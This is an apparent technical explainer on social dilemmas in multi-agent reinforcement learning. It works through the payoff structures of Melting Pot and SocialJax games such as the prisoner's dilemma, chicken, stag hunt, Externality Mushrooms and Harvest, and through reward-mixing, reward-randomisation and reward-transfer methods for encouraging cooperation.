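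Players in this stag hunt benefit from even a small shift towards green. If both pick up one green resource, each holds two-thirds green and earns 2.44, more than the 2 for a hare. On the 5 × 5 grid of Yasir and colleagues, by contrast, unskilled attempts at hunting mostly lost reward.

### Why a pure strategy is always among the best replies

A player whose share of green is x earns

x[pR + (1 − p)S] + (1 − x)[pT + (1 − p)P].

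Neither bracket contains x, so for any given partner the reward is linear in the player's own mixture. It is highest at all green or all red, unless every mixture earns the same. In the worked example, the mostly red player faces a partner with p = 0.8, so its reward is 4 − 1.2x, and it would have earned 4 with no green. The mostly green player's reward is 1 + 1.2x, which reaches its maximum of 2.2 with all green (x = 1).

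Neither player can quite reach these values, because each starts with one resource of each colour. If a player picks up k resources of only one colour, that colour makes up (k + 1)/(k + 2) of their inventory. This is 2/3 after one pickup, 4/5 after three and 6/7 after five, with each pickup adding less than the one before.

Early encounters therefore weaken the dilemma. If each player in the prisoner's dilemma picks up one resource, the four payoffs become R = 2.56, S = 1.44, T = 3.11 and P = 1.89. Greed falls from 2 to 0.56 and fear from 1 to 0.44. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but mutual cooperation now yields only 0.67 more than mutual defection, compared with 2 more in the original matrix.

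### When taking turns beats yielding

Melting Pot's chicken fails the two-player condition 2R > T + S, since 2R is 6 and T + S is 7. Two players who take turns, one holding green while the other holds red, each average 3.5 per encounter, compared with 3 if both always yield. The game still meets the looser N-player definition, which omits this condition.

Counting green resources is therefore a poor measure of how well a pair of players does in this game. A pair that alternates perfectly collects green resources only half the time but earns more than a pair that always collects them. Calling the alternating pair half as cooperative would be misleading, since each player accepts the lower payoff in its turn.

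The advantage of taking turns depends on nearly pure strategies, which players need time to build by collecting resources. The table shows the two players' combined reward if each picks up k resources of a single colour.

| Pickups per player | Share of the chosen colour | Both collect green | One collects green, the other red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 5.78 | 5.22 |
| 3 | 4/5 | 6.08 | 5.72 |
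| 6 | 7/8 | 6.13 | 6.13 |
| 10 | 11/12 | 6.11 | 6.39 |
| Pure strategies | 1 | 6 | 7 |

Under the same matrix, either taking turns or mutual yielding can earn players more, depending on how long they collect resources before they meet. Taking turns earns more only after more than six pickups each. With the inventories in the worked example, two players who swapped roles would average 2.86, while two who each collected three green resources would earn 3.04.

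### What the grid adds to the matrix

On the grid, agents commit to a strategy gradually and partly in view of each other. An agent can see only its own inventory, but it can watch which resources its partner collects or notice which ones are missing from the map. In chicken, an agent that sees its partner collecting a lot of red has reason to collect green, so collecting red early and visibly can work as a threat. In the stag hunt, seeing a partner collect green makes green more attractive. In the prisoner's dilemma, red is the better reply whatever the partner collects, so within a single encounter the information doesn't change the best choice.

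An agent can also infer its partner's mixture afterwards from the reward. A chicken player that was 80% green earns 1.6 + 1.8p, where p is its partner's green share, so a reward of 1.96 implies its partner was 20% green. In the stag hunt, the reward is 4xp + 2(1 − x), where x and p are the agent's and its partner's stag shares. This hardly varies with p when x is small, so an agent that has settled on hare gets little evidence from its rewards that its partners have started hunting stag.

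Collecting also takes time. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) reports that players in the two-player games freeze for 16 steps after an encounter and return to the map 5 steps after that. Suppose each pickup takes 4 steps and the players meet as soon as they finish collecting. Two cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma earn 2.56 each after one pickup and 2.84 after five. But they earn 0.10 per step in the short round and 0.07 in the long one, so meeting early gives more reward per step even though it leaves them less committed.

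Either player can end the collecting phase by hitting the other with a beam, and the player who is hit can't refuse. According to the documentation of a later port, meltingpot-pz's *The Matrix*, no encounter can take place until both players have collected at least one resource, and three beam hits destroy a resource. The second rule would let a player remove a green or red resource from the map without collecting it.

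How quickly resources regrow is less certain. Madhushani and colleagues describe a 10-step delay followed by a 20% chance of regrowth at each step, but the chance is 2% in meltingpot-pz. The average wait after the delay is 5 steps at 20% and 50 steps at 2%, so players' preferred colour could run short far more easily at the lower rate.

Shortages create an incentive that the matrix doesn't contain. Agapiou and colleagues point out that when a player's seven partners in the eight-player prisoner's dilemma all collect green, green often runs out, which makes it hard for the player to score well by cooperating. If most players collected red, red would become scarce and defecting would take longer. Shortages therefore make defecting more tempting when most others cooperate and less tempting when most others defect. This may partly explain why Guo and colleagues found mainly greed when they measured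 whole policies in their version of this game, although the matrix also contains fear.

With eight players, an agent can also choose whom to hit. In chicken and the prisoner's dilemma, any player earns more against a partner with a larger share of green resources, and in the stag hunt the same is true for any player who holds some green. Stag hunters therefore have reason to seek each other out, as defectors in the prisoner's dilemma do to seek out cooperators. Cooperators can look for each other too, but a defector may find them first.

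With two players, the same pair meets repeatedly, so the threat of permanent defection can sustain cooperation in this prisoner's dilemma if the discount factor from one encounter to the next is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2. Agapiou and colleagues' agents use a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so this requires encounters to be at most 68 steps apart.

In the eight-player version, players are off the map for 50 steps after each encounter. If they met at random, a player would meet the same partner in about one of every seven encounters, so those meetings would be at least 350 steps apart on average. A reward that far ahead is discounted to about 3% of its value, so the threat of retaliation by one particular partner has almost no effect.

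### What self-interested agents learn

Agapiou and colleagues trained agents with three reinforcement learning algorithms for a billion steps each, three times per substrate. In the two-player games, they trained five agents at a time and drew two different ones for each episode, so no agent met a copy of itself. Unlike the agents in the 2017 experiments, these agents had networks with memory, so they could respond to earlier encounters that had left no visible trace.

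The agents learned to meet more often. Trained agents in the two-player games usually have more than 50 encounters per episode, while less trained agents have fewer because they take longer to interact. An episode lasts about 2,000 steps on average, since it runs for 1,000 steps and then has a 10% chance of ending after every further 100. At 50 encounters, a round averages 40 steps, and players spend 21 of them frozen or off the map, which leaves at most about 19 for collecting resources and meeting. In chicken, so few steps make it hard to collect the seven or more resources that would make taking turns worthwhile.

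The published learning curves show only the average return per player, so they can't show who cooperated. The problem takes a different form in each game:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, a pair that defects after one pickup earns 1.89 each per encounter, and a pair that cooperates after five earns 2.84. Sixty of the shorter rounds and forty of the longer ones both add up to about 113.
- In chicken, an average hides who yielded. The unequal pair in the worked example averages 2.86, while two players who each pick up one green resource earn 2.89 each.
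- In the stag hunt, two players with half-green inventories earn 2 each, the same as two committed hare hunters.

A rising curve may therefore mean more cooperation or just more frequent encounters. Scores were also misleading in Coins, another Melting Pot game. Agapiou and colleagues used the score of an agent acting at random as the bottom of their scale. That agent did so badly in Coins that all the trained agents appeared to do well, but the team watched them play and found that none had learned to cooperate.

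Later studies that trained agents on the same games include *RPM* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) and *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025). Qiu and colleagues also measure performance by average return, which leaves the same ambiguity. Guo and colleagues count the green resources agents collect in their eight-player prisoner's dilemma, because returns alone don't capture behaviour. This count is more direct, but an agent that collects 40 green and 40 red resources scores higher than one that collects 20 green and no red, even though its mixture is less cooperative.

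Madhushani and colleagues recorded average inventories of both colours in all three two-player games, which avoids that problem. But the average can be the same for a player that alternates between green and red as for one that always carries an even mixture. In chicken, where alternating can be the better arrangement, a researcher would need the inventories from each encounter to tell the two apart.

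Another part of the same study gives the clearest evidence that the matrix affects what agents learn. Madhushani and colleagues first trained a varied set of partners by giving them different degrees of concern for other players' rewards. They then stopped the partners' learning and trained a self-interested agent against them. This agent learned to adjust its behaviour to its partner in chicken and the stag hunt, but in the prisoner's dilemma it learned to use the same policy with every partner.

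This result fits the payoff matrices. In chicken and the stag hunt, the better colour to collect depends on the partner, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma adjusting to the partner helps only if the partner reciprocates. Differences in skill probably don't explain the result, because the rules were the same in all three games. But the partners had stopped learning, so the result shows only how a self-interested agent responds to fixed policies, not where two such agents end up when both are still learning.

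## Externality mushrooms and rewards that fall on other players

In the collecting games, players affect one another mainly when a beam brings two of them together. In Externality Mushrooms, another Melting Pot substrate, they have no such encounters and affect one another by eating mushrooms instead. A mushroom's colour determines whether the reward goes to the eater, the whole group, or everybody except the eater. An externality is a benefit or harm that a player's action causes others but that the player's own reward does not reflect. Because the rules set the size of each externality, a reader can calculate much of the conflict between private and group interest without training any agents.

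### The four mushrooms

Agapiou and colleagues use five players in this substrate. Its full name is Externality Mushrooms: Dense, and its rules are these:

| Colour | Eater gets | Each of the other four gets | Group total | Steps to digest | Spoils after | Chance of regrowth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 75 steps | 25% when a player eats any mushroom |
| Green | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 | 5 | 100 steps | 40% when a player eats green or blue |
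| Blue | 0 | 0.75 | 3 | 10 | 200 steps | 60% when a player eats blue |
| Orange | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | – | – | 100% when a player eats orange |

Players can't move while digesting, so a player who eats a green or blue mushroom loses time as well as reward. Uneaten mushrooms eventually spoil and disappear.

Eating an orange mushroom also destroys each red mushroom on the map with probability 0.25. If there are 12 red mushrooms, three disappear on average, and each would have been worth 1 to whoever ate it. A selfish player therefore has no reason to eat orange, but a player who wanted the others to eat green might, since it could remove much of the temptation to eat red while losing only 0.1 itself.

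### Private and group reward

Suppose first that each of the five players eats one mushroom, and ignore the time it takes. If x of the other four eat green, a player gets 0.4(x + 1) by eating green and 1 + 0.4x by eating red. Red is better by 0.6 whatever the others do, yet all five get 2 if everyone eats green and only 1 if everyone eats red. Greed and fear are both 0.6, so this is a prisoner's dilemma for any number of cooperators. The conflict is sharper with blue mushrooms, because a player gets 1 more by eating red than blue, but all five would get 3 if everyone ate blue.

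An agent that cares about the others would choose differently. Suppose it counts a reward of 1 to another player as worth w to itself. Red is then worth 1, green 0.4 + 1.6w and blue 3w. Blue overtakes red once w passes 1/3, and green overtakes red only at 0.375, by which point blue is already ahead of both. Green is therefore never such an agent's first choice, although it looks like the natural compromise. (Thresholds of this kind are related to what researchers call a game's self-interest level.)

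Digestion changes these comparisons. If a player walks m steps to reach each mushroom, the group earns an average of 1/m from red, 2/(m + 5) from green and 3/(m + 10) from blue for each step the player spends walking or digesting. All three rates equal 0.2 when m = 5. Red is best for both the group and the eater when walks are shorter, and blue is best for the group when they are longer.

| Colour | Eater's reward per step, 3-step walk | Group's reward per step, 3-step walk | Eater's reward per step, 10-step walk | Group's reward per step, 10-step walk |
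|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Green | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Blue | 0 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.15 |

With a 10-step walk, the immediate rewards still form a prisoner's dilemma. With a 3-step walk they don't form a dilemma, because five red-eaters earn 0.33 each per step and five green-eaters earn only 0.25 each. On a dense map, where walks are likely to be short, any conflict would have to come from something other than the immediate rewards.

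*SocialJax*, which Guo and colleagues published at a 2026 machine-learning conference, includes a version of the same world in which red mushrooms take 10 steps to digest, green 15 and blue 20. Each colour still takes about five steps longer than the last, but an agent that eats red now also stands still for 10 steps, which is enough to make blue best for the group at any walking distance. With a 3-step walk, the group earns 0.08 per step from red, 0.11 from green and 0.13 from blue. Orange mushrooms also differ. They reduce every agent's reward by 0.2 instead of destroying red mushrooms.

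### Does eating red do damage later?

Agapiou and colleagues present the mushrooms as an exception among their social dilemmas. They say a prosocial or antisocial act affects all the other players without delay, so the world is a sequential social dilemma but not an intertemporal one. This is true of the rewards, since the other four players get their 0.4 as soon as one player eats a green mushroom and miss out as soon as it eats a red one.

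The color of mushroom a player eats affects which colors grow back. Eating green can bring back green and red, and eating blue can bring back all three, but eating red can bring back only red. Agapiou and colleagues warn, in describing two of their test scenarios, that players who eat only red will deplete the mushrooms. In one of the two, this ends all future reward. The harm is delayed and falls on everyone. Guo and colleagues rate the long-term impact of decisions in their mushroom world as high, the same rating they give Harvest and Cleanup.

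The size of the delayed harm depends on how many chances for regrowth each eaten mushroom creates. The published rules give the probabilities of regrowth but not this number. If each eaten mushroom creates n separate chances for each eligible colour, a red mushroom leaves n/4 new red ones on average, so red would replace itself if n were 4 or more. The designers expect a diet of red to exhaust the map, so n is presumably less than 4, though spoilage could also help deplete the map.

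A calculation with n = 1 gives an idea of the scale. Assume that every new mushroom has room to grow and that somebody eats it before it spoils. A red mushroom pays the group 1 and leaves a quarter of a red mushroom on average, which leaves a quarter of a quarter, and so on. The total is 1/(1 − 0.25), or 1.33. The total for green, G, includes the red and green mushrooms that follow it:

G = 2 + 0.25 × 1.33 + 0.4G, so G = 3.89.

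The total for blue, B, includes all three:

B = 3 + 0.25 × 1.33 + 0.4 × 3.89 + 0.6B, so B = 12.22.

| Colour | Group reward at once | Group reward from later mushrooms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| Green | 2 | 1.89 | 3.89 |
| Blue | 3 | 9.22 | 12.22 |

Under these assumptions, three-quarters of a blue mushroom's value to the group comes later. A different n would change the figures but not the order of the colours. With n = 2, each blue mushroom would leave 1.2 new ones, so blue mushrooms would spread until they ran out of room or players.

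Delayed effects matter most when players have only a short walk to the next mushroom. Over a few steps, everyone then does best by eating red mushrooms, and this is a mistake only because it causes a shortage later. Hughes and colleagues call this pattern intertemporal, so the designers' description may be backwards on a dense map.

### Apples, rivers and ore

In Harvest the harm to others comes almost entirely later. An eaten apple pays 1 to the player who takes it, and the others lose nothing at that moment except the apple. Agapiou and colleagues give the chance that an apple grows back in an empty cell, which depends on how many apples remain within a distance of two cells:

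| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more | 2.5% | 40 steps |
| Two | 0.5% | 200 steps |
| One | 0.1% | 1,000 steps |
| None | 0 | never |

Taking one of three neighbouring apples makes an empty cell between them five times slower to regrow an apple. If a patch has one apple left, with 12 empty cells in range, the next apple takes about 84 steps to appear on average. Agapiou and colleagues note that a player alone on the map has no reason to eat the last apple unless the episode is about to end, but a player in a group has an incentive to eat it before somebody else does. This incentive corresponds to fear in the matrix games.

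Leaving apples uneaten protects the supply in Harvest because they help nearby apples grow, but uneaten mushrooms spoil and leave nothing behind. A group that wants more mushrooms later has to eat green and blue ones now.

Cleanup delays a benefit instead of a harm. A player cleaning the river gives up time that it could have spent picking apples, each worth 1 to the picker, and apples grow in an orchard that any player can use. In the version described by Guo and colleagues, the river stays clean for the first 50 steps, and after that a tile becomes polluted with probability 0.5 at each step. If f is the polluted share of the river, the chance that an apple grows is

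α × (θ_d − f)/(θ_d − θ_r),

with the fraction kept between 0 and 1. Growth is at its maximum, α, when pollution is at θ_r or below and stops when it reaches θ_d. Suppose these thresholds are 0 and 40%. At 30% pollution apples grow at a quarter of the maximum rate. At 50%, cleaning a few tiles has no effect on the apples, because the players have to bring pollution below 40% before any grow. A cleaner who works alone may never see a result, which makes the value of cleaning hard to learn as well as hard to keep for oneself.

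Coop Mining has no such delay. Players mine two kinds of ore with a beam. A player who mines iron alone gets a reward of 1. Two players who both hit the same gold ore within three steps get 8 each, but a player who gets no help with gold gets nothing. Treated as a single choice, this gives R = 8, S = 0 and T = P = 1, a stag hunt in which gold is the better choice if the partner joins in with a probability above 1/8. The stag hunt of Yasir and colleagues has almost the same threshold, 0.12, and their agents often failed to learn to hunt together. Coop Mining should be easier because gold ore changes appearance after the first hit, so a second player who sees this can choose between 8 and 1 without having to guess what its partner will do.

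In Coop Mining, helping others also benefits the helper. A player who helps mine gold gets 8 and gives its partner 8, whereas a player who eats a blue mushroom gives 3 to others and gets nothing. The rewards are immediate in both cases, so timing alone doesn't determine whether selfish agents will cooperate.

### What selfish and shared-reward agents do

*SocialJax* lets researchers compare all four worlds under the same training methods. Its nine worlds run on graphics processors, thousands of copies at a time, and training is at least 50 times faster than with the publicly available training code for Melting Pot. Guo and colleagues used PPO to train some groups of agents on individual rewards and others on a reward shared by the whole group. The groups had five agents in the mushroom world, six in Coop Mining, and seven in Harvest and Cleanup. All the agents in a group shared one network,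 but the learning curves were nearly identical when each agent had its own.

The team also counted one cooperative behaviour in each world.

| World | What the team counted | Individual reward | Shared reward | Individual as a share of shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Externality Mushrooms | Blue mushrooms eaten | 4.07 | 19.55 | 21% |
| Harvest (open map) | Apples left on the map | 0.91 | 23.68 | 4% |
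| Cleanup | River tiles cleaned | 9.28 | 109.54 | 8% |
| Coop Mining | Gold mined | 298.21 | 521.56 | 57% |

The counts measure different things, so the percentages in the last column are only a loose comparison. Still, selfish agents came closest to the shared-reward groups in Coop Mining, the one world where cooperating rewards the cooperator directly. They left hardly any apples in Harvest. In the mushroom world, they ate about a fifth as many blue mushrooms as the shared-reward agents. The selfish agents may have eaten some of these by accident, or because they had learned that blue mushrooms keep the map stocked.

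Immediate externalities shouldn't make cooperation any easier for a selfish learner, because the reward goes to other agents whether it arrives now or later. They should help an agent that takes others' rewards into account, since it can connect the reward with the mushroom it has just eaten. Guo and colleagues also trained agents of this kind, using a method called social value orientation (SVO). Each agent has a target angle, and its actual angle is

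arctan(average reward of the others / own reward).

The agent loses reward in proportion to the gap between the two. At a target of 90°, it aims for the others to earn while it earns nothing. At 45°, it aims for equal earnings. At 0°, it aims to earn while the others get nothing, whereas a selfish agent is indifferent to what the others get. In training, agents with a 0° target ate 0.02 blue mushrooms, while selfish agents, trained on individual rewards, ate 4.07.

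| Return at a target angle of | 0° | 22.5° | 45° | 67.5° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Externality Mushrooms | 5.94 | 51.26 | 291.55 | 321.22 | 400.85 |
| Harvest (open map) | 79.71 | 68.96 | 68.28 | 238.40 | 254.54 |
| Cleanup | 0.02 | 0.06 | 50.58 | 1,060.25 | 1,410.53 |
| Coop Mining | 210.26 | 207.96 | 415.99 | 630.32 | 647.61 |

The mushroom and mining returns rise sharply between 22.5° and 45°, reaching 73% and 64% of their final values. In Harvest the return at 45° is no higher than at 0°, and in Cleanup it is only 4% of the return at 90°. Both are much higher at 67.5°. We would expect this if agents can cooperate with less concern for others when their actions affect others immediately. Leaving an apple on a Harvest tree doesn't change anyone's reward on that step, so a mild preference for equal earnings gives the agent little reason to leave it.

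This explanation is tentative. The worlds differ in many ways besides timing, and Guo and colleagues tuned the strength of the SVO penalty for 90°, so it may not suit smaller angles. The Cleanup results also disagree with another set from the same project. Here the return keeps rising all the way to 90°, but in the other set agents did best when they valued others' apples half as much as their own.

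More altruism doesn't always improve the outcome either. In open Harvest, agents with a 90° target left 37.67 apples on the map, compared with 23.68 for the shared-reward agents. Guo and colleagues suggest that altruistic agents sometimes avoid picking apples so that others can have them. The researchers' measure counts unpicked apples as cooperation, but no agent gets any reward from them.

### Which classic game do the mushrooms resemble?

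There is evidence for all three classic games. The immediate rewards, counted per mushroom, form a prisoner's dilemma for any number of cooperators. Guo and colleagues classify the mushroom world as chicken in a table, but their Schelling diagram shows fear without greed, as in a stag hunt.

The same table lists Coop Mining under stag hunt, but the game's diagram mainly shows greed. The two games' labels and diagrams are therefore paired the opposite way from what the canonical matrices would suggest. For Coop Mining, the choice of defectors may be the reason. The defectors were agents trained on individual rewards, and they mined plenty of gold. They took both iron and gold as they found them, whereas a hare hunter never joins a stag hunt. Guo and colleagues explain that agents trained on a shared reward tend to neglect the iron, which leaves more for the defector.

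They don't explain the mushroom diagram, but regrowth could produce it. Return to the assumption that each eaten mushroom creates one chance of regrowth per eligible colour. A player has time to eat only one of two mushrooms, a red and a blue, before both spoil. Assume also that all five players are equally likely to find any new red mushroom, that someone eats every new green one, and that every player who eats blue is equally likely to eat each new blue one. Eating the red mushroom is then worth 1.07 to the player, almost all of it immediate. Eating the blue one brings nothing at first, but if x of the other four players also eat blue, its later value to the player is

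0.94 + 1.125x/(x + 1).

| Other players who eat blue | Value of eating red | Value of eating blue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.51 |
| 2 | 1.07 | 1.69 |
| 4 | 1.07 | 1.84 |

Red is the better choice if nobody else eats blue, because the player then has to eat all the new blue mushrooms itself and never receives the 0.75 that each one gives to others. If at least one other player eats blue, some of those rewards come back and blue is better. This is a stag hunt with a low threshold. Blue takes longer to digest, however, which raises the threshold. With the digestion times in *SocialJax* and a 5-step walk, a rough estimate that accounts for time suggests that blue is worthwhile only if about three other players eat it too.

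The calculation holds only if every extra mushroom has room to grow and a player to eat it. If other players already keep the map full, eating one more blue mushroom adds little, and red's immediate advantage makes it the better choice. Agapiou and colleagues seem to have this situation in mind when they suggest that players can live on red alone if two others eat green, but should eat some green themselves if the others eat only red, which are the best replies in chicken. Additional cooperators can therefore raise or lower the incentive to cooperate, depending on whether mushrooms are scarce enough for each one to affect the supply.

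## Changing the rewards that agents learn from

A selfish agent that eats a blue mushroom gives 3 units of reward to other players but gets none of it, so it has little reason to eat another. Researchers can change the reward the agent learns from without changing the map, the objects or the other rules. The simplest change is to add a share of the other players' rewards to the agent's own.

### Mixing in a share of the partner's reward

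Suppose each player learns from

(1 − w) × own reward + w × partner's reward.

At w = 0 the player is selfish, and at w = 1/2 it counts both rewards equally. When both players cooperate or both defect, they earn the same, so mixing leaves R and P unchanged. It changes only the unequal outcomes:

- S becomes (1 − w)S + wT
- T becomes (1 − w)T + wS

Mixing reduces both greed, T − R, and fear, P − S, by w(T − S). Greed disappears at w = (T − R)/(T − S) and fear at w = (P − S)/(T − S).

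| Canonical game | Greed | Fear | No dilemma above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 1 − 3w | −1 − 3w | w = 1/3 |
| Stag hunt | −1 − 3w | 1 − 3w | w = 1/3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 − 4w | 1 − 4w | w = 1/4 |

Mixing rewards moves every matrix diagonally towards the lower left on the plot of fear against greed. The canonical prisoner's dilemma has equal greed and fear, so it moves directly into the quadrant with no dilemma. Prisoner's dilemmas with unequal greed and fear become a different game first. In Melting Pot's version (R = 3, S = 0, T = 5, P = 1), fear disappears at w = 0.2 and greed at w = 0.4. At w = 0.3 the payoffs are R = 3, S = 1.5, T = 3.5 and P = 1, which is chicken. A prisoner's dilemma with more fear than greed, such as R = 4, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 2, becomes a stag hunt instead.

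Counting both rewards equally doesn't always make cooperation the better choice either. At w = 1/2, greed is gone only if 2R is at least T + S, and fear is gone only if T + S is at least 2P. Greed remains in Melting Pot's chicken because the players would earn more in total if exactly one of them yielded than if both did, so even players who share everything still have to settle who yields. In the 5 × 5 stag hunt of Yasir and colleagues, fear remains. At w = 1/2, its players get 25 each for hunting together, 2 each for foraging and 0.5 each if only one hunts. Their interests no longer conflict, but mutual foraging is still an equilibrium.

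The results also depend on whether both players mix rewards. In the canonical prisoner's dilemma, a player with w above 1/4 cooperates whatever its partner does, so a selfish partner defects and earns 4 while the prosocial player earns 0. In chicken, a lone prosocial player with w above 1/3 always cooperates and earns 1, while its selfish partner defects and earns 4. The stag hunt is the only one of the three games in which a selfish partner does best by cooperating too, because it earns 4 by cooperating and 3 by defecting.

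### Why one prosocial player can be enough in a stag hunt

Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer built on this property in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*. They considered a designer who controls only one of two learning agents and cares only about that agent's reward. They proved that making this agent more prosocial widens the range of starting beliefs from which the pair ends up hunting together. An agent hunts if it expects its partner to hunt with a probability above

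[(P − S) − w(T − S)] / [(R − T) + (P − S)].

In the canonical stag hunt, an agent that gives weight w to its partner's reward and 1 − w to its own does better by hunting when the probability that its partner hunts exceeds (1 − 3w)/2. This threshold falls from 1/2 for a selfish agent to 0 at w = 1/3, so a prosocial agent starts hunting when a selfish one would still forage. Its partner then meets a hunter more often, learns that hunting earns more reward, and starts hunting too.

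In their matrix experiments, joint hunting earned 2, foraging earned 1 whatever the partner did, and the payoff for hunting alone varied. Agents were either selfish or had w = 1/2. Since T equals P here, fear disappears only at w = 1, so w = 1/2 halves the threshold without removing it. For example, if the payoff for hunting alone is −2, the threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.375. The results fit this calculation. Having one prosocial agent made joint hunting more likely but didn't guarantee it, and helped almost as much as having two.

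With five players, the effect of making one player prosocial depended on who it was and how the players were connected. On a star-shaped network, where four players each play only with the one in the centre, making the central player prosocial greatly raised the chance that everyone hunted. When all five played with one another, a single prosocial player had little influence.

Prosocial training failed in a third game, the weak-link game. Five players each choose an effort from 0 to 5, and each player's reward is a multiple of the lowest effort chosen, minus the player's own effort. Coordination stayed poor even when all five were prosocial and the multiple was high. If everyone chooses an effort of 2, a player who moves to 3 lowers its own reward without raising the minimum. The other players gain nothing, so caring about their rewards doesn't give it a reason to increase its effort.

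Peysakhovich and Lerer also trained pairs on 5 × 5 grids, including two games that gave different results:

- In their Markov Stag Hunt, a plant is worth 1 and a shared stag 5 to each agent, while an agent that meets the stag alone pays a penalty. The stag moves towards the nearest agent.
- In their Harvest, which is unrelated to the apple game of the same name, a young plant gives 1 to whoever picks it. A mature plant gives 2 to both agents, so it pays to wait if the partner also waits.

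One prosocial agent helped in Harvest but made little difference in the Markov Stag Hunt. The researchers attribute this to what agents experience before they are trained. In Harvest, an agent moving at random often picks a mature plant by accident, and if one agent waits, the other easily learns to wait. In the stag hunt, the agent being chased usually meets the stag alone, so even a prosocial agent learns to avoid it. Two prosocial agents did better, because each had a reason to come to the stag and spare its partner the penalty. In a version where the stag ran away, agents never learned to hunt, even when the penalty was moderate, because changing the reward can't help agents learn from successful hunts that almost never happen.

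The guarantee also depends on the partner learning. If the partner follows a fixed policy of foraging, a prosocial hunter keeps incurring the penalty. If part of a game is a prisoner's dilemma, a selfish partner can exploit the prosocial agent in that part.

### Training on randomised rewards

Another approach changes the rewards only during training. In *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, Tang and colleagues (2021) train agents in many copies of a game with randomly altered rewards. They then return the resulting policies to the original game, keep the best and continue training there.

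Training on games with random payoffs can find cooperation that ordinary training misses. In a stag hunt with R = 4, S = −20, T = 3 and P = 1, hunting is the better choice only if the partner hunts with a probability above 21/22, so gradient learners that start at 1/2 learn to forage. Suppose instead that all four payoffs are drawn independently from the same range. Two identical learners starting at 1/2 learn to always hunt if hunting is better both against a partner who hunts half the time and against one who always hunts. This happens in 3/8 of the random games, so after ten draws the chance that at least one pair has learned to hunt is 1 − (5/8)¹⁰, or about 99%. When that pair returns to the original game, neither hunter gains by switching to foraging, since 4 is more than 3.

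Yasir and colleagues' two-stage training, which at first rewarded only joint hunting, worked similarly. With randomisation, the researcher doesn't need to know which behaviour to encourage, but it solves only the problem of finding an equilibrium. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, some random games would also produce cooperators, but further selfish training under the original payoffs would turn them back into defectors.

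### How much of its own reward a player can keep

A designer can choose the rewards of the agents it trains, but not of agents trained by others. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, instead propose a contract. Before the game, each of n players agrees to keep a share s of what it earns and divide the rest equally among the others. The contract moves actual reward between players, whereas a prosocial weight changes only the agent's training signal.

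The self-interest level, s*, is the largest share of their own rewards that players can keep while cooperation remains the best choice whatever the others do. With two players, s is 1 − w, so the earlier thresholds give 3/4 for the canonical prisoner's dilemma and 2/3 for chicken and the stag hunt. Exactly at these values, players are indifferent in at least one case. When s* is high, small transfers are enough to make cooperation the best choice.

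When only one player adopts a prosocial weight, that player becomes more cooperative, whereas a transfer by one player makes the other cooperate. Suppose one player in the canonical prisoner's dilemma gives away 35% of its reward and the other gives away nothing. The recipient now benefits when the giver earns more. If the giver defects, the recipient gets 1.40 by cooperating and 1.35 by defecting, so it cooperates. The giver still does best by defecting and keeps 2.60 of its 4. Both earn more than the 1 they would get from mutual defection without the transfer.

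Larger groups need larger transfers. Willis and colleagues extended the games so that each player chooses one action, plays it against everyone else, and receives the average payoff. With the canonical payoffs, s* is 3/(n + 2) in the prisoner's dilemma and 2/(n + 1) in the other two games.

| Players | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken and stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
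| 7 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

In a larger group, a player gains the same amount by defecting, but the benefit of its cooperation is spread over more players, so each of them has less reason to give up reward to encourage it. Transferring rewards only to specific players can avoid this problem. If players stand in a ring and each one's cooperation benefits only the next player, they can resolve the dilemma in a ring of any size by each keeping 3/4 of their own reward and giving the rest to the player whose cooperation they depend on.

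A contract may still leave players with a coordination problem. In one of the team's examples, a three-player game, the group earns the most, 7 in total, when exactly two players cooperate. Equal transfers can make each of the three best outcomes an equilibrium, but they can't determine which player should defect. Unequal transfers can, if the players agree in advance who that will be, and each player then keeps only 3/11 of its own reward.

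Players may also refuse to sign. In chicken, a driver who thinks the other will yield anyway expects a payoff of 4 without the contract and only 3 with it. Willis and colleagues acknowledge that no such agreement is rational for every belief a player might hold. The players also need a common currency and a way to enforce the contract, such as a court, a self-executing contract on a blockchain, or programs that can inspect each other's code.

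### Measuring the self-interest level in grid worlds

Nobody can list all the policies in a grid world and check whether cooperation is always best. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du, Leibo and Luck therefore estimate s* by making selfish agents share more and more of their rewards until the agents change their behaviour.

1. Train one selfish agent alone, then add players one at a time.
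2. Once the group is complete, introduce reward sharing and keep training while s falls in steps.
3. Find the value of s that gives the highest total reward.
4. Take as s* the largest s whose total reward is not statistically worse than that.

Starting from selfish policies makes the test demanding because the agents have to unlearn behavior that already earns them reward. The team used PPO with a separate network for each agent, ran each experiment with five random seeds, and trained for 18 million steps at each stage.

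| World | Players | Estimated s* | Weight on own reward relative to one other player's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 7 | between 0.29 and 0.33 | between 2.5 and 3 |
| Cleanup | 7 | between 0.25 and 0.29 | between 2 and 2.5 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 5 | none: not a dilemma | – |

Agents in Harvest had to give away about 70% of their rewards, compared with 25% in the two-player prisoner's dilemma. This difference may be due more to the size of the group than to unusually harsh incentives, because agents in the seven-player matrix games had to give away about 67% and 75%, almost the same as in the grid worlds.

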